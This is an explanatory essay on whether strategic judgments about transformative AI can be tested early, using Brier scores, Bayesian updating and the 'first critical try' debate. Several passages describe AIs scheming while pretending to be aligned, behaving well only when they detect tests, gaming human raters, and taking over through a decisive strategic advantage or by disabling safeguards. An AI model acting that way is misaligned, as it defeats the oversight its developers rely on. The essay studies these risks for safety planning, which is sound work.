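# Whether judgments about long-term AI strategy can be tested before the decisive outcome

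## What a strategic judgment about AI contains and what would count as feedback

A strategic judgment about AI is a claim about which course of action towards transformative AI (AI that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) will lead to better long-term results. Company leaders, officials and the researchers who advise them make such judgments when they argue for racing ahead, slowing down, or putting AI systems in charge of the research. They disagree a great deal about events that nobody has lived through, so it matters whether anyone can test these judgments early enough to act on the result.

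One example of a strategic judgment is that the leading laboratory should pause for six months before handing its safety research to AI systems. Real plans come close to this. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, described a "Plan C" in which a leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on work against misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) and then hands over to AIs. In the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the leader is one to twelve months ahead. It stops scaling up its models once they can automate both AI research and ongoing safety work, spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy, and leaves the rest for the AIs to use afterwards. After the pause, the developer defers to the AI systems, which means letting them make decisions that humans do not or cannot check. Redwood Research's *How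 do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes full deference as covering nearly all the work of building successor AIs, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions.

### Four parts of one piece of advice

The six-month advice contains forecasts of events, a claim about causes, a comparison between options and a weighing of values. An adviser can be right about some of these and wrong about others.

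The forecasts are the easiest to see. Someone who recommends the pause presumably expects that no rival will overtake the laboratory within six months and that its leaders will keep to the pause. Both forecasts will turn out to be true or false. The recommendation depends heavily on the one about rivals. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to pace AI development. The signatories stated that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Anyone who agrees with them should expect a laboratory that pauses alone to be overtaken.

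Advice to do something is different from a forecast that people will do it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, is labelled "a recommendation, not a prediction". If no laboratory ever pauses, that counts against a forecast of pauses but is not evidence for or against the advice to pause.

The causal claim is that six months of extra work would make the AIs safer to hand over to. This is also either true or false, but nobody can observe which, because it compares what happens with the pause to what would have happened without it. Views on it differ widely. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), argued for roughly a decade of slower development to allow time to solve alignment, and six months would seem negligible by comparison. Some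 opponents of pausing think that alignment research stalls when researchers have no newer models to try their ideas on. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* argues that more capable AIs speed up safety work more, so a company with only a few months available should use them late.

A judgment in favour of pausing for six months also includes the claim that this is better than the alternatives, such as carrying on, pausing for one month, or handing over to weaker AIs straight away. Redwood Research estimates a chance of perhaps more than 90% that well-prepared AIs would manage the risks with only about a month of lead remaining, but expects that a company will in practice have to guess how to divide its lead between the time before handoff and the time after. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favours slowing down. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory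 has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. But he also described a serious argument against slowing down, which is that defenders will need much smarter models to protect people against other AIs.

A comparison of strategies is true or false once somebody has fixed what counts as better, but a bad result does not refute it. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* grants that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of its own plan, and still recommends the plan as the best use of limited resources. If the plan is the best use of those resources, recommending it was good advice even if the takeover happens.

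Some invented figures show where values come in. Suppose that pausing cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 12%, and raises the chance that a reckless rival wins the race from 10% to 25%. Treat the two as separate outcomes, count a takeover as a loss of 1, and write *w* for how bad the rival's victory would be on the same scale. Pausing is then better when

0.08 > 0.15 × *w*,

that is, when *w* is below about 0.53. An adviser who sets *w* at 0.3 will recommend the pause, and one who sets it at 0.7 will oppose it, even if they agree on every probability. No later event will show either of them to have had the wrong *w*. (Philosophers dispute whether value claims can be true or false at all, but even those who think so don't expect the news to settle them.) Redwood Research would keep value-laden questions about the long run, such as how to govern the Earth, in human hands after the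 AIs have taken over strategy. That seems sensible, but *w* sits in the middle of an ordinary strategic decision, so the line between the two is hard to draw.

### What makes feedback useful

Outcome feedback is information about how a judgment turned out that reaches people who can still use it. A historian in 2090 may know exactly how the six-month pause went, but that knowledge won't count as feedback for the laboratory because it will come too late to use.

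Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuition and Gary Klein studied its successes, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and a chance to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the learner needs immediate and accurate feedback, which experience can supply only if the task is predictable. For advice about AI, this means the feedback has to be timely, repeated, clear and attributable to the judgment.

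Feedback is timely if it arrives before the next decision of the same kind. Repetition matters because any one result reflects luck as well as skill. Feedback is clear when people who disagreed beforehand can agree on what happened. Clear feedback on the six-month pause would be hard to get, because at the end somebody must estimate whether the next AI is scheming, meaning that it pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that producing this estimate involves hard-to-check tasks, which have no clear test of success and which human judges assess unreliably. The laboratory could therefore finish its pause without knowing whether it had worked.

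Attribution is the requirement people most easily overlook. Kahneman and Klein retell how an early twentieth-century physician often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. His feedback was quick, frequent and clear, but he learned the wrong lesson from it. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it races because it is sure that its rivals will, they speed up in response, and it takes their behaviour as proof that it was right.

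Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, calls an environment "kind" when people get timely and accurate feedback and "wicked" when they don't. Taking one action can also hide what the alternatives would have led to, which is a large part of why advice is hard to score. In wicked environments, people may become more confident without becoming more accurate. People can also stay confident despite accurate feedback. As an army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure of his judgments. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he continued to feel just as sure about each new candidate.

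Kahneman and Klein discuss an earlier review of the professions that found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. One difference was that the first group got better feedback. Of these jobs, the intelligence analyst's is probably most like an AI strategist's.

### Calibration and the Brier score

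Forecasts, at least, can be scored against outcomes in a standard way. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the Brier score because forecasters were gaming existing scoring systems by issuing forecasts they did not believe. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an adviser gives 80% to "a rival releases a comparable model within six months" and a rival does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If none does, it is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Somebody who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

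The score removes the reason to shade a forecast. Suppose a forecaster really believes that the probability is *p* but announces *q*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on *q*, so the forecaster does best by reporting their honest belief, *q* = *p*.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. Suppose the adviser makes ten forecasts at 80%. If eight of the events happen, calibration is perfect and the average score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. If only five happen, the average is 0.34, which is worse than saying 50% every time. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) reports a series of 85 rain forecasts that were poorly calibrated. Rain fell 7% of the time when the forecast chance was below 20%, and only half the time when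 it was 80% or more. So the forecasts separated wet days from dry ones fairly well but overstated the chance of rain.

Good calibration alone is not worth much. In a set of ten forecasts that Brier works through, it rained three times. A forecaster who said 30% on every occasion would have had perfect calibration and no ability to tell one day from another, and would have scored 0.21. The actual forecasts scored 0.095. (Brier's own figures are twice as large, because his formula adds up the errors for rain and for no rain.)

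This kind of feedback requires many forecasts. Suppose one adviser's "80%" events happen 80% of the time and another's happen 60% of the time. After a single forecast, the two are nearly impossible to tell apart. After fifty, about 40 of the first adviser's events will have happened and about 30 of the second's, a difference that luck will seldom hide. The six-month advice alone contains perhaps a handful of forecasts that anyone could score.

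### A daily forecast and a fifty-year treaty

The meteorologist is Hogarth's example of someone in a kind environment. In the passage that Didau (2015) quotes in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, she knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current information, and gets accurate and timely feedback. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day collects 365 scores a year. By the next morning everyone agrees on whether it rained, and the forecast did not affect the weather. Even so, Kahneman and Klein point out that weather forecasters do better on routine temperature and rain than on hail, which they offer as an example of professionals meeting situations they have had little chance to master.

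Someone who advises governments on a treaty meant to limit the training of large AI models for fifty years gets one result, probably after retirement, and people will argue about what it means. The weather forecaster would collect more than 18,000 scores in that time. If no catastrophe has happened, supporters will credit the treaty and opponents will reply that there was never any danger. The treaty will also have changed what states and companies do, so the fifty years won't be a neutral test of the adviser's beliefs about the world. Kahneman and Klein call long-term forecasting of political events impossible because large historical developments are too complex.

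I would be a mistake to conclude that the treaty adviser is beyond all testing.

The same person will usually have views on which states will ratify in the first two years, whether inspectors will get into data centres, and how many violations they will report. Those forecasts resolve early, and anyone can then calculate their Brier scores.

### Scoring the whole and scoring a part

A decisive outcome is one, such as a catastrophe or a lasting settlement, after which nobody can correct the original choice. It can happen before anyone notices. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) illustrates this with *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that has an ending in which AIs take over the world. In that ending, the point of no return comes around September 2027, while the AIs are still pretending to be aligned, and the open takeover may come much later. In between, the people who had decided to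 trust the AIs would keep seeing signs that they had been right.

The question of whether anyone can score the whole judgment is easy to confuse with whether anyone can score any part of it.

A judge could not score the whole of the six-month advice until the decisive outcome, when the score would be too late to help the laboratory. The argument that the choice comes only once starts from this point. The judge would also have to know how things would have gone without the pause. Even a judge who could compare the two histories would need someone to supply the weights, *w*, before calling one of them better. This part of the difficulty has nothing to do with time, so more patience or better records would not remove it.

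Scoring one part of a judgment is a much more modest aim. A partial check is evidence that tests part of a strategic judgment, or the person who made it, without waiting for the decisive outcome. The forecast that no rival will overtake can be given a Brier score when the six months are up. The causal claim is harder to test, but the laboratory could measure in the first few weeks how much faster its safety work goes with AI help. A twofold speed-up would count against an adviser who had promised a tenfold one. Values can't be scored against events, but one can still check whether an adviser is inconsistent, using a low *w* to argue for one policy and a high *w* to argue for another.

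A good result on one part of a strategic judgment may do little to support the whole. Suppose the adviser is right that pausing raises the reckless rival's chance from 10% to 25%, and has a good record on such questions, but the pause lowers the chance of a takeover only from 20% to 18%, rather than to 12%. Pausing is then the worse option for anyone who sets *w* above about 0.13, and no one could have predicted this from the adviser's record on rivals.

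## The argument that the decisive choice is made only once

Some people accept that parts of a strategic judgment can be scored, but doubt that the scores matter much. They argue that humanity will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) for the first time only once, and that if this goes badly enough, nobody will be left to learn from it. In that case, nobody would find out whether an adviser who recommended racing or one who recommended pausing was right.

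This argument combines four premises:

1. The decisive outcome is irreversible. If it is bad, nobody can go back and choose again.
2. It arrives late. The evidence that would show whether the strategy was right comes only with the outcome, or after it.
3. There is only one case, so nobody can collect a series of results.
4. Earlier cases differ in kind from the decisive one. Lessons from weaker AIs, or from other technologies, do not carry over to it.

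They support different conclusions.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody can put a bad decisive outcome right | Irreversibility |
| The result cannot improve the choice that led to it | Irreversibility and lateness |
| Results cannot build up a record that separates good advisers from bad ones | A single case |
| Nothing that people learn beforehand can test the advice | Lateness and difference in kind |

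Only the last of these conclusions would make testing hopeless, and it doesn't depend on irreversibility. Evidence from before the outcome has to come either from early signs in the case itself, which the lateness premise rules out, or from other cases, which the difference in kind rules out. So someone can believe that extinction is permanent and can happen only once, and still think that advice about avoiding it is testable. For testing to be hopeless, the difference in kind also has to be nearly total. If lessons from earlier cases carry over imperfectly, we should be cautious about them, but we can still use them to test the advice to some extent.

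### Where the argument comes from

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gave the premise about irreversibility its standard form. It defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to manage epidemics, wars and industrial accidents by trial and error, because these have happened many times. With existential risks, Bostrom wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors", so societies have to foresee the threat and pay for prevention in advance.

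One of Bostrom's own examples shows that a judgment can be tested even if the decisive choice is made only once. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could have learned from that mistake, but physicists now know by other means that it was impossible.

The phrase "first critical try" is associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky (2022) wrote in *AGI Ruin* that researchers must get alignment right the first time they run an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a misaligned AI at that level would kill everyone. He thinks most of the danger comes from having only one try. If people had unlimited retries, he would expect them to work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. He also granted that researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems first.

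Yudkowsky argued separately that those weaker systems differ in kind. Developers have to train an AI at a level where its mistakes don't kill them, so its good behaviour must carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones. An AI that could kill and replace its programmers has an option that no earlier AI had. Some problems may also appear only late. His example is an AI that schemes against its developers. If scheming is about average in how early it appears, roughly half of superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after scheming does. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to forecast all of them, produce them, and find solutions that still work on an actual superintelligence.

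In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) asked why the usual process of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it might fail. A sudden jump in capability is one possible reason, but he was more interested in less dramatic ones. Suppose a software executive pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers will make the program fail silently, and the executive will no longer see what needs fixing. Wentworth thinks that training AIs on human ratings has the same effect. One system trained this way learned to hold a hand in front of a ball so that it looked to a human observer as if it were grasping the ball. He also discussed leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did harm that only decades of large-scale use could reveal. The feedback came late even though there was no single moment of decision.

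Carlsmith (2024) notes in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that any action can be called a critical try if it relies on an assumption that would be disastrous to get wrong. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water assumes that it contains no deadly poison, and would have no chance to learn from being wrong. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't show how dangerous a choice is. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer but similar enough settings. Carlsmith thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that no such practice is possible, which he points out is a separate claim from there being only one try.

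Yudkowsky (2026) returned to the subject in May of that year with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), which compared the problem to war and space probes, where a bad enough failure ends the project. In the long exchange that followed, one commenter asked whether every extinction threat would count as "one-shot". If the term means only that extinction is irreversible, it adds nothing to the word "extinction". Another commenter replied that a try is critical when making it is likely to prevent further attempts. A government that spots an asteroid early can send one mission, watch it fail and send another, so it has a deadline but more than one try. If the only defence is a shield close to the Earth, nobody finds out whether it works until the asteroid arrives. The second commenter's definition seems more useful because it depends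 on what people can observe while there is still time to act.

### From aligning a system to choosing a strategy

Bostrom was writing about risk in general, but later writers were mostly concerned with aligning an AI system, where people try out a design by running it. The four premises apply rather differently to a strategy such as the six-month pause.

Some strategies are easier to reverse than others. A laboratory that pauses can start work again, whereas one that hands control to misaligned AIs may never regain it. A pause may not be fully reversible either, since the laboratory might not recover its lead, and one commenter argued that a ban or pause is also a one-shot problem. Still, strategists can partly choose how many retries to leave themselves. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo described two ways to do this. Developers could test AIs in conditions so close to the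 real ones that the critical try is no longer really the first, or they could add enough monitoring and redundancy that a failure would not be catastrophic. A strategy that secured time for either would weaken the argument that the decisive choice is made only once.

There are also fewer earlier cases for testing judgments about strategy than judgments about AI behavior, because nobody can run thousands of races between superpowers the way a developer can run thousands of tests on a weaker model. But there is less reason to think the earlier cases differ fundamentally from the decisive one. An AI may behave well in tests because it has worked out that they are tests. Governments and company boards can bluff too, but the people making decisions in three years will probably resemble those making them now. A claim about how rivals respond to a pause should therefore carry over better than a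 claim about how a superintelligence behaves when nobody can stop it, though this advantage shrinks as AIs take over more of the decisions.

Late evidence is often a bigger problem for strategy, as with the fifty-year treaty. It is also harder to tell which decision caused a bad outcome, since a pause that ends with misaligned AIs may still have been the right decision, followed by poor technical work.

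Wentworth points out that people who know little about software cannot tell good software engineers from bad ones, so they cannot improve their choice of engineers by trial and error. The point fits strategic advice better than engineering, because officials choosing between AI strategists are in much the same position but lack even the obvious sign of failure that a program gives when it crashes.

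### How much one outcome teaches

Suppose a government adopts a plan for developing superintelligence. Adviser A says the plan has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and adviser B says 40%. An official thinks the two advisers are equally likely to be right. The government carries out the plan, and no catastrophe follows.

The official should now ask how strongly each adviser expected this. A gave it a probability of 0.9 and B gave it 0.6, so the likelihood ratio is

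0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

Multiplying even odds by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of A, which is a probability of 60%. The official has learned something, but not much, because there was still a 60% chance that things would go well if B was right.

Even correct Brier scores can make a result like this, which comes from a single event, look more decisive than it is. A scores 0.1² = 0.01 and B scores 0.4² = 0.16, sixteen times as much.

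Repetition would make the evidence much stronger. After eight separate uneventful outcomes, the odds in favour of A would be about 26 to 1. After twenty, they would be 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. But nobody could safely collect that evidence. If A is right and each trial carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through twenty without one is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If B is right, the chance is about 1 in 27,000.

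If the catastrophe happens, the evidence favours B by 0.4 / 0.1, or 4 to 1. An official who started with even odds should then give B 80%, but there may be no officials left. If a catastrophe would leave no survivors, anyone able to compare the two advisers afterwards will have seen the outcome that favours A. So if B was right, there is a 60% chance that people will survive and wrongly shift towards A, and a 40% chance that nobody will be left to compare the advisers.

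How much the official can learn from one outcome depends on how far apart the advisers' estimates were. If B had said 20%, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, and a good outcome would have moved the official only from 50% to 53% in favour of A. If B had said 90%, the ratio would have been 9, and the same outcome would have moved the official to 90%. Some disagreements about AI are this wide. In his comment on Yudkowsky's post, Kokotajlo put the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies carry on with their current plans to race. So it is an exaggeration to say that nothing can ever be learned from one outcome.

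But the example assumes that everyone can tell nothing has gone wrong. If misaligned AIs were still pretending to be aligned, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, the official would be updating on an outcome that had not yet happened. The official also would not see how the rejected options would have gone.

### Strategy as a series of smaller choices

One reply is that a company developing AI makes many strategic decisions rather than one, including which models to release, how long to test them, what to tell its rivals and when to slow down. It sees the results of many of these decisions within months. An adviser involved in a hundred of them will be wrong about some and can learn from those mistakes.

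Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy of composition to infer that a whole project can be retried because its parts can. A shoe company can redesign its shoes many times, but its founders usually get one attempt to make the company succeed before they run out of money or hope. His main example is France, which began building the Maginot Line in 1929 to prevent a sudden German victory. The French command thought an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would leave time to send troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell. France could survive losing a skirmish, but once it had fallen, it could not go back and fortify the Ardennes.

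Yudkowsky is right that the whole can be a single attempt even when its parts are not. It doesn't follow that the parts provide no evidence about the whole. An investor who can't run the company twice can still learn something about the founders from their shoes. And France did have a warning. As Yudkowsky mentions, some war games in the 1930s suggested that Germany might come through the Ardennes, and the French ignored them. France had one war to get right, but it also had a partial check on its plan, years before the decisive outcome. (Some commenters objected that the Line was supposed to channel an attack through the Low Countries, so the fortifications themselves did roughly what France built them to do. That does not affect the point about the war games.)

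Many small choices can also provide less evidence than one would expect from their number. The figure of 3,300 to 1 is correct only if the twenty outcomes are independent. Suppose instead that a company makes twenty decisions on the assumption that an AI which behaves well in tests is aligned. If the assumption is false, the mistake may do no harm until the AI is powerful enough to take over. The first nineteen uneventful results would then provide very little evidence about the twentieth.

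Having several decisive choices would not be reassuring either. Kokotajlo expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI will help build the next and any of them could be misaligned. If the only difficulties were a single critical try and people's usual optimism about their own projects, he would put the chance of success at about two thirds. Two independent tries at those odds would both succeed only 44% of the time.

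### Whether early failures resemble later ones

The gradualist reply disputes the claim that the decisive case differs in kind from earlier ones. It holds that AI systems improve step by step, so the faults of a dangerous system should show up first, in milder form, in systems that people can still correct. AI companies that release one model after another, and use what happens to improve the next, rely on this idea. If the reply is right, it weakens the one-time argument more than any other reply does, because the claim that nothing can test the advice beforehand depends on the earlier cases being different.

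A passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* argues that humans would not align a superintelligence directly, but would first have to align or control a slightly weaker AI, then use its help with a stronger one, and so on. ("FOOM" is slang for a very sudden rise in AI capability.) A commenter in the 2026 thread quoted a reply to *AGI Ruin* by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who expected people to learn a lot from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks, another researcher quoted in the thread, wrote that AIs may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to respond.

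Yudkowsky answers that a gradual process can still lead to new conditions. For example, the Mars Observer spent eleven months travelling to Mars, and NASA lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had been leaking past a valve and collecting in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment on the ground, but no ground test reproduced eleven months in zero gravity. Nielsen (2026) gives a similar example in *Which Future?*. The designers of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15.

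AI poses a further difficulty that these projects lacked, because an AI may try to work out whether it is being tested and behave well if it thinks it is. Rockets, as Kokotajlo says, don't try to work this out. Yudkowsky compares the problem to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, since a clever thief will return the ten dollars to get the billion.

Whether a change is gradual also depends on how fast people can respond to it. A commenter said, in terms of control theory, that a system is lost when it goes off course faster than anyone can correct it. France expected the Germans to move more slowly, and its own forces to mobilise faster, than they did. A change that takes two years is gradual for a company that can retrain a model in a month, but not for governments that need five years to negotiate a treaty. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence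 of Yudkowsky's recent book with Nate Soares, likewise says that the book's core arguments do not depend on an intelligence explosion. Slow progress is not certain either. Christiano is one of the best-known gradualists, but according to a second-hand report in a comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defines as the economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one.

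Much of the 2026 exchange was about who had misread whom. Christiano had complained that Yudkowsky often moves between claiming that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and claiming that they can't learn anything about it beforehand. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had only ever said that people would not learn enough. One of them compared this to asking whether a painter will sell enough pictures to cover the rent, which can't be answered by saying that selling pictures brings in money.

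Marks then restated his view that there will be critical tries, but that the chance of disaster at each one depends heavily on how people have prepared with weaker AIs. He wrote that a forecast that ignores this preparation will be substantially worse. He thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much such work helps, and that the new post had done nothing to settle the disagreement. A commenter had made much the same objection to Wentworth in 2022, arguing that iterative design can work to varying degrees rather than simply succeed or fail. Wentworth answered that relying on it to align AGI would fail with a probability close to 1.

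Marks seems to be right about where the disagreement lies. Nobody in the exchange defended the claim that earlier cases teach nothing, and without that claim there is no general reason to think strategic advice is untestable. The remaining question is how much a given piece of earlier evidence should count.

Small satellites give a rough idea of how much other people's launches can help and how much risk can remain. A former aerospace engineer wrote in the same thread that until about 2009, around half of cubesats (tiny satellites made from off-the-shelf components) either never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20%, which the engineer attributed mostly to experienced companies launching many copies and to newcomers buying parts that had already flown.

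### Whether there is a decisive moment at all

Some gradualists go further and deny that there will be any point at which AIs go from being unable to take over the world to being able to. They expect systems to keep becoming more powerful and society to keep adjusting to them. If they are right, there may be no decisive choice, and the premise that there is only one case would hardly apply.

Carlsmith links the first critical try to the moment when AIs first gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning roughly that they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He describes four forms of this advantage. A single AI might be able to take over alone, or several might be able to by coordinating. In the other two, many AIs might disempower humanity without coordinating, because they all seek power within either a short period or a long one.

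Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent any single AI from reaching this position by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Preventing a group of AIs from reaching it would be harder, because people will probably depend on some AIs to restrain others. Uncoordinated power-seeking over a short period is harder still to guard against, since cutting off communication between the AIs would not be enough to stop it. If it were spread over a long period, people would have more time to notice and correct each case. So there could be a decisive situation even if the gradualists are right that no single AI will ever be able to take over. Carlsmith adds that people won't necessarily know when they are in such a situation.

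Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) instead disputes the claim of irreversibility, since a mistake caught in time is not decisive. It argues that even if developers cannot solve alignment, they can solve the problem of catching and fixing misaligned models, and should make this a top priority.

The means of correction may itself fail. NASA engineers could update the Viking 1 lander's software from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They could not send another update to fix the mistake, and never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that a way of making corrections reduces the danger of an inaccessible probe but does not remove it. The same is presumably true of AI safeguards. *Putting up Bumpers* is about early AGI systems, and its approach should work best while they are too weak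 to disable the bumpers.

Even if there is no decisive moment, strategic advice may be no easier to test. Wentworth quotes a scenario by Christiano in which companies, police forces and legislators pursue whatever is easiest to measure, with more and more help from AI. Reported crime falls because the police suppress complaints, and investors' advisers persuade them that they are having an effect on the world. People gradually lose influence over where society is going, and they may never all agree that things have gone wrong. Many people would be alive to compare advisers A and B, but they would have no agreed date on which to score them and might not agree about what had happened. Advisers who expect gradual change can reduce this problem by saying in advance which measurements would show that people were losing control, and how bad those measurements would have to get before the advice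 changed.

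## How near-term events bear on a long-term claim

An adviser can link a long-term claim to questions that will be answered within a few years by saying in advance which events would change the advice. How much the answers can reveal about the claim depends on how closely those events are related to it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters in this area face slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Researchers have since asked people on both sides of the argument about AI to find better proxies, and have measured how much each proxy would change their views.

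### Splitting a long-term forecast

Call the long-term outcome U and the near-term event C. U might be an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, and C might be the discovery, by 2030, that an AI can copy itself and evade shutdown. The rules of probability require that

P(U) = P(U|C) × P(C) + P(U|not C) × P(not C).

P(U|C) is a conditional forecast, the probability of U if C happens. Today's forecast of U is an average of the forecasts the same person would hold after learning that C happened or that it didn't, weighted by how likely they think each case is.

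If a forecaster thinks good reasons for alarm will probably turn up, their forecast should already be higher, so nobody can coherently expect to become more worried. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that one sceptic applied this reasoning in the middle of a forecasting project. The sceptic saw about a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, realised that it might therefore be too low, and multiplied it by ten.

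The table shows two invented forecasters.

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that C happens | 50% | 10% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| Chance of catastrophe if C happens | 24% | 0.5% | 23.5 |
| Chance of catastrophe if C does not happen | 16% | about 0.08% | 15.9 |

The worried forecaster's numbers fit the equation because 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the sceptic's numbers do too. If C happens, both become more worried, but the gap between them widens, because the worried forecaster's estimate rises by 4 percentage points and the sceptic's by less than half a point. The gap narrows only if C doesn't happen.

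Ratios give the opposite result. The worried forecaster starts with a figure about 167 times the sceptic's. If C happens, the ratio falls to 48 because the sceptic's figure more than quadruples. If C doesn't happen, the ratio rises to about 206. Both measures are valid, but an official deciding how much to spend on safety will probably care about the percentage points, while the ratios better show how far each person's view of the world has shifted.

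Each forecaster also expects the other to move towards their own view. The sceptic thinks C is unlikely, and so expects the worried forecaster to end up at 0.1 × 24% + 0.9 × 16% = 16.8% on average. The worried forecaster expects the sceptic to rise to about 0.29% on average. Their forecasts of C can be scored once it is known whether C happened. If it did, the sceptic's 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and the worried forecaster's 50% gets 0.25. But nobody can score their conditional forecasts before the long-term outcome is known. If C happens, the worried forecaster will believe 24% and the sceptic 0.5%, and there will be no way to tell from C alone which of them has drawn the right conclusion from it.

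### What an answer is worth

A question's value of information is how much a person expects its answer to change or improve a judgment. The simplest version averages the size of the change, regardless of direction. By this measure, C is worth 4 points to the worried forecaster and about 0.08 points to the sceptic.

Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic version, because they thought that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Write D(*q*, *p*) for the improvement in log score (the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens) that someone expects from moving from *p* to *q*, if *q* is right:

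D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The value of information is then

P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U)).

They also divided this value by its maximum for that person, which is the value of an infallible oracle about U. On this scale, C is worth about 1% of an oracle to the worried forecaster and about 4.4% to the sceptic. The sceptic learns more relative to their initial uncertainty, even though their forecast hardly moves in percentage points.

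These measures are about beliefs, but an adviser needs to know whether an answer would change a decision. The six-month pause in the earlier example cut the chance of a takeover by 8 percentage points and raised a reckless rival's chance of winning by 15. Suppose the 8 points are an average, and a quick experiment is equally likely to show the true figure is 14 or 2. An adviser who sets *w*, the badness of the rival's victory, at 0.7 counts the harm from pausing as 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. This adviser would oppose the pause without the experiment, since 0.08 is less than 0.105. If the experiment showed 14 points, they would support the pause, for a net gain of 0.14 − 0.105 = 0.035. If it showed 2, they would still oppose it. The experiment is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.035 = 0.0175 to them, as much as cutting the chance of a takeover by 1.75 points.

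An adviser who sets *w* at 0.1 would pause after either result, so the experiment has no value for their decision, even though it changes their beliefs just as much. A question can therefore be very informative about AI risk and still not help anyone choose between two strategies.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

A crux is a question that will be settled soon and whose answer would change someone's long-term view. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration to find cruxes. People who disagree in such a collaboration have to describe each other's positions fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

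The institute recruited 22 people. The eleven sceptics had all taken part in an earlier contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they gave AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Nine were superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions) and two were domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

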